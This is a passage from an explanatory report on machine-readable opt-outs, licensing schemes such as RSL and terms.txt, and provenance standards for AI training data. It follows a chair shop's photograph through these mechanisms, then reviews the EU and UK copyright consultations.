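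To opt out, the photographer would compute the ISCC of her picture, create a record and declare her refusal there. A developer who found the marketplace's copy would compute its code and look it up in the registry. If the photographer changed her mind, she would only have to update the record, though this couldn't undo past training. The developer must obtain the file before computing the code, so the lookup can prevent training but not the initial download. The study therefore describes a second check, in which developers exclude whole websites before crawling them.

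The registry would not store works, run a licensing marketplace or decide who owns a work. The last limit is serious because generating an ISCC involves no claim of authorship or ownership, according to the standard's scope statement in Genorma's catalogue. The shop, or a stranger, could register the photographer's picture. The study discusses redress and dispute procedures, but somebody outside the registry would still have to settle who owns the work.

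Interviews and a workshop are reasonable ways to find out whether people want a registry and how to organise it, but they can't show how often the codes would miss a copy or flag the wrong picture among billions. A pilot might show this. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the study recommends one before any wider introduction, with a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies.

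STM, a publishers' association, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive to build and maintain and would leave open whether AI companies comply. Earlier, when the British government considered a "do not train" registry, respondents complained that individuals could not opt out across many platforms and copies. Fingerprints partly solve this problem, because one record can cover all recognisable copies. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports both an EU registry and a common opt-out standard. The Commission has not committed itself, and *European Commission*, a notice from the Greek copyright office OPI, says only that it will consider possible next steps.

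### A price instead of a refusal

The photographer might accept training if somebody paid her. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers state such terms in a form that crawlers can read. The *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025) has editors from Condé Nast, Yahoo, O'Reilly Media and the network company Fastly, among others. More than 1,500 organisations have endorsed it, according to *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026), but endorsements from publishers and networks don't show that AI companies will pay.

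RSL terms are written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag. The main part of a document for the chair shop might read:

```
<content url="/photos/" server="[licence server's address]">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="USD">0.015</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

This licence allows AI training on the shop's photographs for 1.5 cents per crawl. `permits` excludes every use it doesn't list, so the shop needs a second licence for search engines. Because the shop names a licence server, even a free licence would require a token from that server. Other payment types charge for each training use or for each AI answer that the content contributes to. If the terms both permit and prohibit a use, the prohibition applies.

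The shop can point to this document from robots.txt, an HTTP header or a page's code. It can also embed the terms in an image's metadata, where they are as likely to be deleted as a C2PA manifest.

Suppose an AI company's crawler now wants the chair photograph for training:

1. The crawler reads the shop's robots.txt and finds a `License:` line with the address of the terms.
2. It downloads the terms and reads the permitted use, the price and the address of the licence server.
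3. It sends the licence server the terms it wants to accept and the part of the site they cover. It identifies itself with a client ID and a secret that its operator received on registering.
4. The licence server checks the request, enforces the payment terms and returns a licence token, a string of characters that may have an expiry date. RSL leaves the billing system to the server's operator.
5. The crawler requests the photograph from the shop and includes the token in the `Authorization` header.
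6. The shop's web server checks the token itself or asks the licence server whether it covers this photograph.
7. If it does, the shop sends the picture.

A crawler without a valid token receives status code 401 (unauthorised) or 402 (payment required), with the terms or a link to them. It can then go back to step 3. If the licence forbids the request, the code is 403. At this price, 10,000 photographs would cost the company $150.

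Steps 3 to 7 are optional extensions of RSL. A shop that publishes only the terms still sends its pictures to any crawler that ignores them. Even a shop that uses tokens has to distinguish crawlers from customers, whose browsers have no token. The RSL Technical Steering Committee acknowledges that many crawlers use false identities and recommends a separate service to identify crawlers.

RSL also relies on publishers to be honest about ownership. The chair shop has no right to license the photographer's picture for training, but it could still offer a licence and keep the money. The terms can include a warranty of ownership and a link to evidence, but neither is required.

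Baskaran and colleagues object that RSL states terms without creating a record that an auditor could verify later. The specification's `reporting` element partly addresses this because it can require a licensee to report its use of the content, but these reports come from the licensee itself. Baskaran and colleagues propose a ledger that lets outsiders confirm that a transaction took place and that nobody has changed its record. They concede that a company could fetch a page under licence and secretly copy the text into a separate training system.

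### Pay-per-crawl and terms.txt

Cloudflare began testing paid access before RSL 1.0 appeared. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes its Pay Per Crawl service, in private beta since July 2025, which lets a website allow, charge or block each AI crawler that Cloudflare can identify. Crawlers that have to pay receive a 402 reply, and Cloudflare processes the payment. In July 2026 the company said it was starting to turn this into Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer, because the number of fetches is a poor measure of value. Paying per use suits grounding better than training, since usually nobody can tell which answers were influenced by a particular training photograph.

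Chowdhury's objection is that a website gets this kind of enforcement only by routing its traffic through a particular company. He proposes a file called terms.txt, which a site can enforce on its own server. For the chair shop, part of it might read:

```
Path: /photos/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: search allow use=reference
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.002 USD/request
```

Here a crawler uses a method called Web Bot Auth to sign each request with a key that its operator has published, and it states its purpose. The shop's server checks the signature, the purpose and any payment, then returns the picture with a signed receipt. It refuses unsigned requests for these photographs. In Chowdhury's prototype, the checks added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request.

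The signature shows who declared the purpose, but the declaration may be false. A company could declare itself a search crawler, pay nothing, and then train on the picture. Chowdhury accepts that no web protocol can prevent this and relies instead on contracts, later audits and the threat of losing access. He defends the design by arguing that honest crawlers would gain access to paid content and receive proof of what they were allowed to do.

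All three payment schemes also depend on a crawler's operator being willing to pay for a file it may find elsewhere for free. The shop's price doesn't apply to copies of the chair photograph on other sites.

### Conditions other than payment

Some owners care more about credit, or about what people do with a model, than about money. Creative Commons proposed CC signals in 2025 to let the holders of a collection ask AI developers for something in return, such as attribution or support for the collection. It now describes the signals as a form of conditional access and wants protection for public-interest uses alongside them. RSL's payment types also include visible credit with a link to the source and a "good faith" contribution in money or in kind. A server can't check whether a developer will give credit later before it delivers a file, so these conditions depend heavily on goodwill.

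Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) grant broad rights to a model, dataset or program but forbid listed uses, such as harassing people or giving medical advice. Anyone who redistributes the material must pass on the restrictions. The research project BigScience released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022, and the first public version of Stable Diffusion had a similar one. Advocates of open source object that software with restrictions on use doesn't meet their definition of open. The licences' designers reply that developers who release capable models should be able to forbid harmful uses. The restrictions are written in legal prose, and software can usually read only the licence's name. It can therefore detect that restrictions exist but not whether a planned use would violate them.

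## Recording where training data came from

Auditors need provenance records to check whether a developer followed a usage rule. Companies also buy, share and combine datasets, so the records have to make sense to people who did not collect the data. Several organisations have therefore tried to standardise what the records contain.

### The Data Provenance Standards

The Data & Trust Alliance is a consortium of large businesses. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of its members, including American Express, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0 of its Data Provenance Standards, which came out in July 2024. Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, groups the contents into eight areas. If the chair shop sold its product photographs and descriptions to an AI company, the record might look like this:

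| Area | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Source | the shop's own website |
| Lineage | exported from the product database, duplicates removed |
| Legal rights | licence agreement between shop and buyer |
| Privacy and protection | customer names removed, internal access only |
| Recency | photographs from 2019 to 2025 |
| Data type | images and text, made by people |
| Intended use | training a furniture search model |
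| Restrictions | no resale, no training of image generators |

This record covers the dataset as a whole, so it can hide problems with individual items. The shop never had the right to license the photographer's picture for training, but the entry on legal rights lists only the agreement between shop and buyer. The standards also have a field for who issued the data and whether that party owns them. Montgomery (2024), in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*, considers this field especially useful because third parties can republish data as if it were their own, but the field still depends on what the seller enters.

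IBM helped write the standards and then tested them on its own staff. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how dataset developers and researchers filled in records for several kinds of data, then reviewed their answers with ethics specialists. When people struggled, it was usually because of the wording of the standards and guidance, and rarely because they lacked expertise. In one field, they had to state whether the data were anonymised, which requires knowledge of several legal definitions. IBM recommended asking instead for the name of the privacy tool, which the person filling in the form is likely to know.

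In March 2025 the standards body OASIS announced a committee to develop the alliance's work into a formal technical standard. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presented the committee's first draft, dated 7 May 2026, and opened it to public comment until 12 June. The draft comes with schemas, files that software can use to check whether a record has the right fields in the right form. The committee had only eight voting members when it held the ballot recorded in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026). The ballot passed with six votes, all from employees of Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data.

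### Datasheets, Croissant and PROV

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, proposed written documentation for datasets, modeled on the sheets that describe the properties of electronic components. The creator of a dataset answers questions about what it contains, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. A careful datasheet can explain things that a form has no field for, but software can't do much with the answers because they are ordinary prose.

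Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts such information in fixed fields. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a dataset's name, description, licence, creator, publication date, web address and list of files. An optional extension for responsible AI covers much of what a datasheet does. According to the ODI, a British institute that works on open data, the extension records collection and processing methods, sampling decisions, use cases and limitations. Software can find an entry on sampling and reject a badly formatted one, but it can't verify whether the description is accurate.

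Croissant doesn't require provenance. For those who want to add it, MLCommons recommends PROV, a general vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV describes how one thing came from another using entities (such as files), activities (such as a crawl or a filter) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). For a filtered version of the shop's descriptions, a Croissant record might include:

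```
{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "chairs-filtered.jsonl",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "chairs-raw.jsonl" },
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "prov:label": "Language filter, version 3"
  }
}
```

The same kind of statement can apply to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so the shop's record could credit each photograph to the person who took it, if somebody enters the names. W3C's *PROV-DM* has a companion specification with rules for valid records. Software can use these rules to reject a record in which a filter used a file before that file existed, but it can't use them to find out whether anyone ran the filter.

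Croissant 1.1 can also hold usage rules in a standard policy language, so that a program can compare a planned use with the permitted ones. A developer can skip this comparison, so MLCommons (2026) goes too far in saying that the feature makes Croissant "an active enforcer of data governance".

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. If someone finds a security flaw in one component, companies can search their lists for every product that contains it. They could search the same kind of list for every AI model that used a particular data source, and the two main formats for these lists now cover AI as well.

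SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation, has nine profiles, of which only the core one is mandatory. Its *Dataset* profile has two conformance rules, both about licences. Each dataset must have exactly one declared licence, which is what its publisher states, and exactly one concluded licence, which is what the record's author believes to be correct. A difference between the two is a warning to the reader. But SPDX also has a value for making no assertion about a licence, so a record can satisfy both rules without naming one.

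CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. The CycloneDX *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* describes an inventory of a model and its training and test data, software and hardware. The inventory identifies the model by its repository address and a commit hash, a code unique to one version of the repository. A CycloneDX example links a text-to-speech model to its training data and to its "ancestor", the earlier model it was built on, and anyone tracing a source needs both links.

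Governments have begun to ask for such lists. In May 2026 a G7 working group on cybersecurity published minimum elements for AI bills of materials. Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* reports that the elements include each dataset's provenance, content, sensitivity and licence, and the tools that created or modified it. They are guidelines, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says they are expected to change as AI develops.

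The formats overlap, and a developer can combine them.

| Format | Describes | Maintainer | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards | a dataset's origin, handling and permitted uses | OASIS committee | fields and their format |
| Datasheets for datasets | a dataset's making and suitable uses, in prose | no standards body | very little |
| Croissant | a dataset's files, structure and licence | MLCommons | required fields, file hashes |
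| Croissant responsible-AI extension | collection, sampling and limitations | MLCommons | format of the entries |
| PROV | how anything came from something else | W3C | whether the order of events is possible |
| SPDX dataset profile | a dataset as part of a larger system | SPDX AI Working Group | presence of two licence entries |
| CycloneDX | a model and everything that went into it | OWASP and Ecma International | fields, format and internal links |

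### Following one page through a pipeline

Suppose the shop's owner asks an AI company which of its models used the page about the dining chair. Provenance records usually link a product back to its sources, so the company has to search all its records for those that lead back to the page. This works only if the inputs and outputs of every step in between were recorded.

When a company collects a web page, it should store the page's address, the time of the visit, a hash of the content (a short code computed from it) and the usage rules in force. The address alone isn't enough because the site's owner may change the page later. If the page came from Common Crawl, the company should also keep the name of the release and the identifier of the archived record. Text extracted from the page has a different hash, so it needs a document ID that points back to the download.

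Filtering doesn't have to change this ID, but the record should give the filter's version and list the documents it removed. Without that list, the company could not tell a page's owner whether it had removed the page or had no record of it.

Deduplication is riskier because it may keep the marketplace's copy of the description and delete the shop's. A later search for the shop's page then finds nothing, even though its exact words are in the corpus. To prevent this, the surviving document must be stored with the IDs of all the copies it replaced.

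Developers then mix several corpora in chosen proportions, for example by taking a fifth of a web crawl and repeating an encyclopaedia three times. A record that lists only "web crawl, version 7" doesn't show whether the shop's page was selected. To find out, the company needs either the list of selected documents or the code and random seed that reproduce the selection.

Some developers have a language model rewrite documents to produce more training text. The rewritten version may share little wording with the original, so a search for matching text is likely to miss the connection. The only reliable way to trace the new text to its source is to record the original's document ID, the prompt and the exact model version at the time of rewriting.

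Tokenisation turns text into numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The software commonly packs these numbers into fixed-length sequences, so one sequence might contain the end of a recipe, the whole chair description and the start of a news report. The company therefore needs to record the tokeniser's version and keep a table showing which documents each sequence contains and where. It should also record a hash of the finished parameter file and which sequences the training run read, since a run may stop early.

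Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It produces a new parameter file with a new hash, and the smaller dataset may not contain the chair description even though the original model was trained on it. The record must therefore identify the new data and give the original model's hash or commit. A name such as "base model, version 2" is less reliable because the publisher can replace the files published under that name.

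With all these records, the company can trace the page to its document ID, then to the surviving copy, the mixture, the training run, the model and every model fine-tuned from it. If one link is missing, the company can't trace the page past that point.

### Signing a small dataset

A hash lets anyone check that a file is the one in the record. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Unlike the image fingerprints in the proposed opt-out registry, a hash changes completely after the slightest edit to the file.

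Take a dataset of three text files that contain only the letters foo, bar and baz, so that readers can recompute the hashes. The developer lists them in a manifest, shown here with shortened hashes:

```
dataset: furniture-text, version 1
2c26b46b...  shop.txt    source: chair shop
fcde2b2e...  blog.txt    source: furniture blog
baa5a096...  forum.txt   source: public forum
```

The developer then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If `blog.txt` later disappears from the dataset, the result of the checks depends on who removed it and how.

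| What happened | Files match the manifest | Signature valid |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the file only | no | yes |
| Someone deletes the file and its line in the manifest | yes | no |
| The developer deletes both and signs again | yes | yes |
| The developer trains on the blog but never lists it | yes | yes |

The signature shows that the manifest hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. This protects a buyer against tampering by a reseller and makes it hard for the developer to deny making the statement. It does not show that the manifest was true or complete. If the developer had copied `shop.txt` from the marketplace and entered the chair shop as its source, the signature would be just as valid. A signed manifest also doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on these files and no others, which has to be investigated by testing the model.

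The third row may have an innocent explanation, such as the blog's owner asking the developer to remove the text. An honest developer would include the hash of version 1 and the reason for the change in version 2, but one who wants to hide the blog can leave both out. Somebody outside the company would then need a copy of the old manifest, or at least its hash with a date. One option is to publish the hash on a public blockchain. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from an open-source demonstration of the alliance's standards, puts the cost at roughly $5 to $20 per registration and recommends the version-control system Git for most purposes. Git works for a company's internal records but helps less in a dispute with an outsider, because a company that controls its own Git history can rewrite it.

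Automatic tools should compute the hashes, because people make mistakes when copying them. The first example in the Croissant specification has 32-character values in its `sha256` fields, half the correct length. In the CycloneDX guide, an example on GitHub models gives a commit hash that begins with 4c46cd0, but its short form, which should have the same first characters, begins with 244fd47.

### Costs and adoption

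The best figures on how long it takes to clear a dataset for use come from IBM. Montgomery reports that the average time fell over eight months by 58 per cent for third-party data and 62 per cent for IBM's own, while requests rose sharply. IBM changed other technology and procedures in the same months and had no comparison group, so it is unknown how much of the saving came from the standards. IBM calls the standards "a meaningful contributing factor". The figures also measure only speed, so they don't show whether the approved records were accurate.

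Storage should not be a serious obstacle. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the nearly 6 billion entries of LAION-5B would need about 190 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Page addresses would need several times as much. Changing every program in a pipeline to pass on the identifiers would probably be harder, and IBM's figures don't measure that work.

Croissant has spread furthest, with MLCommons counting 700,000 datasets that have Croissant metadata and naming Common Crawl among the users of version 1.1. Much of this growth required no effort from the datasets' creators, because repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle embed the metadata, and software can generate it from existing documentation. Provenance is optional in the format, so the count doesn't show how many of these records include it.

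Records that connect models to datasets are much rarer. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected 152,246 models from Hugging Face, the largest public host of open models. They included every model with at least one "like", along with the models these were built on. They could identify a dataset for only 39,942 models, about 26 per cent, even when they counted datasets listed for an ancestor model. The models referred to 12,514 different datasets, and the researchers could not trace about 19 per cent of these references. A model that names one dataset and omits five others still counts as linked, so the study can't show how complete the lists are.

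### Where the trail ends

Even a developer that keeps perfect records can't trace the lineage of synthetic data beyond an undocumented model. Suppose the AI company has a commercial model write 10,000 descriptions of chairs, and the model's provider doesn't disclose its training data. The company can record the model's name, the date and every prompt, but it still can't tell the shop's owner whether her texts influenced the descriptions. The correct answer is "unknown", but a database that allows only yes or no would probably return "no". The same problem arises when someone fine-tunes a model that has no dataset record, which is the case for most of the models in Jewitt and colleagues' collection.

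Crawlers can also collect synthetic text without recording that it is synthetic. If a shop used a chatbot to write its product page, the crawler records the correct address and date, but not that a model wrote the text. Human copying causes a similar problem. A record that lists the marketplace as the source of the chair photograph correctly shows where the crawler found it, but doesn't help anyone find the photographer.

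Datasets that change constantly are also hard to record. MLCommons advises against publishing a hash for a file that its owner still updates, because the hash would soon stop matching. This is sensible for the publisher, but a developer who trains on the file has to save a copy or compute a hash at the time. Otherwise, nobody can establish later which version the model was trained on.

Some disputes would remain even with complete records, because people disagree about what counts as using a source. If a company trains a model only on rewritten descriptions from a shop's web page, it never trains on the shop's own words. The shop's owner might reasonably reply that the company had nothing to rewrite without her page. A record that keeps the original document's ID lets the company say whether it used the page under either definition.

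## The case for open standards, and the case against relying on them

A developer that wanted to respect every refusal described so far would have to look for a `Content-Usage` line, a `Content-Signal` line, a `tdm-reservation` value, an IPTC field, a signed CAWG statement and an RSL licence. The photographer can't tell which of these a given company reads. Advocates of open standards expect shared signals to reduce the work on both sides, leave developers fewer excuses and give laws a definite standard to refer to. They also hope to keep any one company from controlling access to the web.

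### What a shared standard would change

In *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, a brief for the think tank Open Future, Keller (2026) argues for a common vocabulary that links the existing formats. He considers it neither realistic nor desirable for everyone to use the same format. Translating directly between every pair of the six formats above takes 30 sets of rules (6 × 5, because each direction needs its own). Using the vocabulary of one format as the reference reduces this to ten, two for each of the other five.

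Translation works only where the categories match. A TDMRep refusal covers all text and data mining, so software that converted it to `train-ai=n, ai-use=n` would lose the part that covers non-generative models. Converting `train-ai=n` to a TDMRep value would refuse far more uses than the owner did. According to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), one participant defended a catch-all category because it would let owners refuse everything and then allow only the uses they understand. The group later dropped the category.

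The case for open standards also applies to provenance records. The Open Data Institute describes open standards for data as reusable agreements that make data easier to publish, share and use. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, called for universal provenance standards in its 2024 position paper *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*.

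A shared standard would also make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know about a reservation. Creative Commons complains that existing tools are not respected, but it also acknowledges that developers find it hard to determine a work's copyright status and comply with reservations. According to Keller's *LAION Round 2*, published by Wolters Kluwer, LAION argued in a German lawsuit that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can find, understand and classify it without misinterpretation. If courts took that view, every ambiguous format would favour the developer. A published vocabulary weakens this defence for pages that carry the signal, but not for the marketplace's copy of the chair photograph, which never carried it.

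Some allies of AI developers also want legal certainty. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that an opt-out needs clear criteria for when a reservation of rights is valid, and that in practice this means standardised, machine-readable reservations.

### Three privacy signals

Three earlier signals, all concerned with personal data, show how much depends on the law behind a standard.

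| Signal | What it states | Duty to honour it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), 2002 | a website's own privacy practices | no specific duty | browsers accepted false statements, and most dropped it |
| Do Not Track, 2009 | a user's wish not to be tracked | none in the United States | the standards group closed in 2019 without a finished standard |
| Global Privacy Control, 2020 | a user's refusal to let a business sell or share personal data | yes, in California and some other states | regulators enforce it, unevenly |

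P3P let a browser compare a website's stated privacy practices with the user's preferences. Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites that sent no suitable code, so sites had a reason to send one whether or not it was accurate. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in the codes of about a third of some 33,000 websites. In place of a code, Google sent a sentence saying that it was not a P3P policy, and the browser let the cookies through.

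Do Not Track let a browser send websites a one-line request not to track the user. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups spent years arguing over what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the request by default, and advertising associations replied that they didn't have to honour a choice the user hadn't made. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the request but let them ignore it, and most did.

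Global Privacy Control is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, a header with the value 1. But it invokes a right Californians already had, and state regulations require businesses to accept the signal as a valid way to exercise that right. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. When Mozilla removed Do Not Track from Firefox in 2025, it pointed users to Global Privacy Control because more sites respect it and some regions enforce it. Enforcement is still incomplete, and in September 2025 regulators in three states announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared to ignore the signal.

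Global Privacy Control differed from Do Not Track mainly in having a narrow meaning and a regulator who could penalise companies. Three cases can't show which of these mattered more. The EU's opt-out is backed by law, as Global Privacy Control is, but its signals still lack an agreed meaning, as Do Not Track did. The opt-out is also harder to police, because anyone can send the privacy header and check which advertising trackers still load, whereas developers train models where outsiders can't observe them, on copies that may have lost the signal. A dispute like the one over Internet Explorer's default could also arise, because EU law requires an express reservation by the rightsholder and some web hosts set refusals on their customers' behalf.

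### Creators who want to be asked first

Many creators' groups object to having to opt out at all. Copyright normally requires the user to ask permission, but an opt-out makes creators responsible for stopping uses they may never hear about. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* describes opt-out exceptions as turning copyright "on its head". AEPO-ARTIS, an association of performers' organisations, says rightsholders have complained for years that they can't make their rights reservations work in practice.

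Some evidence suggests that not opting out doesn't mean consent. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* reports that when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10 per cent did. Yet in polls, including one of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, creators overwhelmingly want developers to ask permission and pay. These were different people answering different questions, and some AudioSparx members may have liked the deal. But the gap is wide, and people tend to leave defaults alone.

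Biga replies that no rule can maximise both developers' access to data and owners' income, and that a duty to license every item would be a major barrier. He also points out that copyright still applies to what a trained model generates. This does little to help a photographer who loses customers because a model can produce new pictures of chairs.

A right to be asked would not guarantee payment either. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* finds that the vast majority of publishers cannot get direct deals with AI companies. Creative Commons proposes a levy that would finance a general fund for open information but would not give individual owners a right to payment.

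Creators object more to the legal default than to the standard. The same vocabulary can also record permission (`train-ai=y`), and under an opt-in law developers would have to treat "unknown" as a refusal. Creators still have reason to be wary of better signals, because a convenient way to opt out makes it easier for a government to defend the opt-out rule they oppose.

### Signals that reach further than copyright

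Developers worry that a request will become an obligation broader than copyright. Keller reports that this fear grew in the IETF group after the Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt and "any subsequent version" that the IETF shows to be workable. Some participants suspected the EU of trying to extend its rules worldwide through a technical standard. Keller correctly answers that the vocabulary draft is not a version of robots.txt, but the worry is plausible because the companion draft would add a line to robots.txt.

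Copyright doesn't protect facts, so an assistant can generally report the chair's dimensions in its own words without permission, but a shop that writes `ai-use=n` asks it not to. Public-interest groups share the developers' concern because they fear for users' rights and freedom of expression. The IETF minutes record a similar concern about assistive technology, such as a generative model that a blind customer might use to describe the chair photograph. The co-chair, Mark Nottingham, told members that the group was writing a preferences framework, not a legal one. If legislators later made the preferences binding, they would have to add the exceptions themselves. Keller wants the vocabulary to state that preferences operate within such legal limits.

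Blocking threatens researchers and archivists more than signals do. Rightsholders cannot opt out of the EU's copyright exception for scientific research, but the exception helps a university little if a website's server refuses its requests. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative warned that restrictions aimed at commercial AI also close much of the web to academic and non-commercial projects. *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes a similar case against Cloudflare's one-click blocking, arguing that it may leave only privileged services able to crawl some content.

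Besides a standard, Creative Commons therefore asks for a research exception that neither contracts nor technical barriers can override, and for a right to share research datasets so that others can reproduce the results.

Advocates of open standards can argue that a signal with separate rules for different uses of content gives sites an alternative to blocking all crawlers. But a site will choose the signal only if it trusts companies to obey it. Otherwise it will block crawlers, which keeps out an archive's crawler that identifies itself but may still let in one that disguises itself.

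### Companies that deploy first

Keller worries most that the companies running the web's infrastructure can fix the meaning of a signal before a standards body has finished discussing it. Cloudflare published Content Signals while the IETF group was deadlocked. About 21 per cent of websites used its network in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google's crawler math turns against it as the open web pushes back*. Cloudflare also blocks crawlers and is testing ways to charge them, so it can define a preference, enforce it and collect payment. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare Declares Content Independence* (2025) describes the company's default blocking as a new phase of "data enclosure".

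Keller traces Cloudflare's influence through the versions of RSL. The first version, from July 2025, drew on the IETF vocabulary. The September version dropped the reference and followed Cloudflare's terms, and version 1.0 mentions the IETF vocabulary only as a possible later addition. Cloudflare has put the Content Signals text in the public domain, so anyone may use the terms, but only Cloudflare controls their definitions. Keller also objects that RSL favours organisations able to manage licences and payments, and that it treats a site owner's technical control as if it were copyright.

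Keller co-edits the IETF vocabulary, so he isn't neutral. His evidence is a comparison of published specifications, which can show who adopted whose terms but not whether crawlers follow them. Later events support him only in part. In July 2026 Google's John Mueller wrote that, as far as he knew, no crawler or language model used Content Signals. A network can publish a signal on a fifth of the web, but the signal has no effect if AI companies don't read it. Three months later, four of those companies promised to read Kelley's token. The companies that read signals seem to have at least as much early influence over a standard as the network that publishes them.

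There is a reasonable case for letting large companies go first. The Do Not Track negotiators sought consensus for years without finishing a standard, and the AI Preferences group has been missing its deadlines since August 2025. A crude signal that the largest developers read may protect more photographs than a careful one that never gets approved. But outsiders have less say when companies go first, which was Cooper's objection to the four companies' token.

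An open format also doesn't stop a dominant search engine from dictating terms to websites that need its traffic. This is partly a matter for competition law. *Case For Neutral Web Index* (Cooper, 2026) lists a European Commission investigation, opened in December 2025, into Google's use of online content for AI, and a Brazilian tribunal's call in April 2026 for proceedings on possible abuse of a dominant position.

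### The Commission's consultation on Measure 1.3

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise, under Measure 1.3, that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and that they will comply with certain other machine-readable opt-out protocols. A protocol qualifies if a European or international standards body has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" through an EU-level process. The Commission wants to publish a list of the generally agreed protocols. Even with that list, developers could not safely ignore other opt-outs, because Measure 1.3 leaves rightsholders free to reserve their rights in any other appropriate manner.

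To prepare the list, the Commission ran a survey from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, including a two-week extension (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*). It asked about seven tools from a study that the EU's intellectual property office had published in May 2025. Keller objects that the study was already out of date. Two of the tools, ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry, had shut down along with the company behind them, and two others did not work as opt-outs. Content Signals and RSL were missing because they appeared after the study.

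Wide adoption is probably the hardest condition to meet. The think tank Open Future reported in its survey response, *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), that TDMRep had seen limited use, mostly by news publishers close to its development. Open Future knew of no public deployment of TDM.ai, which relies on ISCC fingerprints. The Do Not Train registry had attracted several million entries but was no longer accessible. The condition is also somewhat circular, since publishers have little reason to adopt a format before developers have to read it.

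The survey was open to rightsholders, model providers, academics, standards bodies and many others. Several organisations with a format to promote took part or planned to. In *EU Commission seeks views on protocols for TDM rights reservation expression*, STM welcomed the survey as an opportunity for the "legitimisation at EU level" of TDMRep. IPTC had created one opt-out mechanism and helped develop others. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, later asked the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata alongside the shortlisted protocols.

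CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* summarises the survey's outcome as "strong disagreement", without giving the number of respondents or how they divided. Survey answers can reveal that a format is badly documented or hard to implement, but not how many websites use it, whether crawlers obey it or what photographers who never heard of the survey would prefer.

The Commission held a first workshop on 2 June 2026, and participants disagreed there too. De Champris reports that the Commission then delayed the second workshop, where participants were supposed to agree on the list. He complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations and so left AI developers underrepresented. The eligibility rules admitted associations of rightsholders but had no category for associations of technology companies. However, the Commission invited every signatory of the Code by default,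 so the largest developers could speak for themselves.

The European Commission had not published its list by early September, and on 19 October Creative Commons still found "no agreed standard". The Commission intends to review the list at least every two years once it is published, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

The law behind the list may change in the meantime. In March 2026 the European Parliament declared the existing framework insufficient for generative AI. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it is reviewing the Copyright Directive, including the exceptions for text and data mining. A further consultation on copyright and AI ran until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event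 piracy in new consultation* (2026).

### The British consultation

In late 2024, the British government asked whether to have an opt-out at all. LexBlog lists its four options: keep the existing law, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception without an opt-out, or create one with an opt-out and transparency rules. The government preferred the last.

The consultation drew over 11,500 responses, according to Osborne Clarke, from creators, academics, lawyers and AI developers, among others. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* reports that 88 per cent favoured requiring licences in all cases. Only 3 per cent backed the government's proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. People chose whether to respond, and creators had strong reasons to do so, so these figures can't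 measure public opinion. The count also gives one illustrator the same weight as an association with thousands of members. The figures do show that the government's compromise had failed to win over the creators it was partly meant to satisfy.

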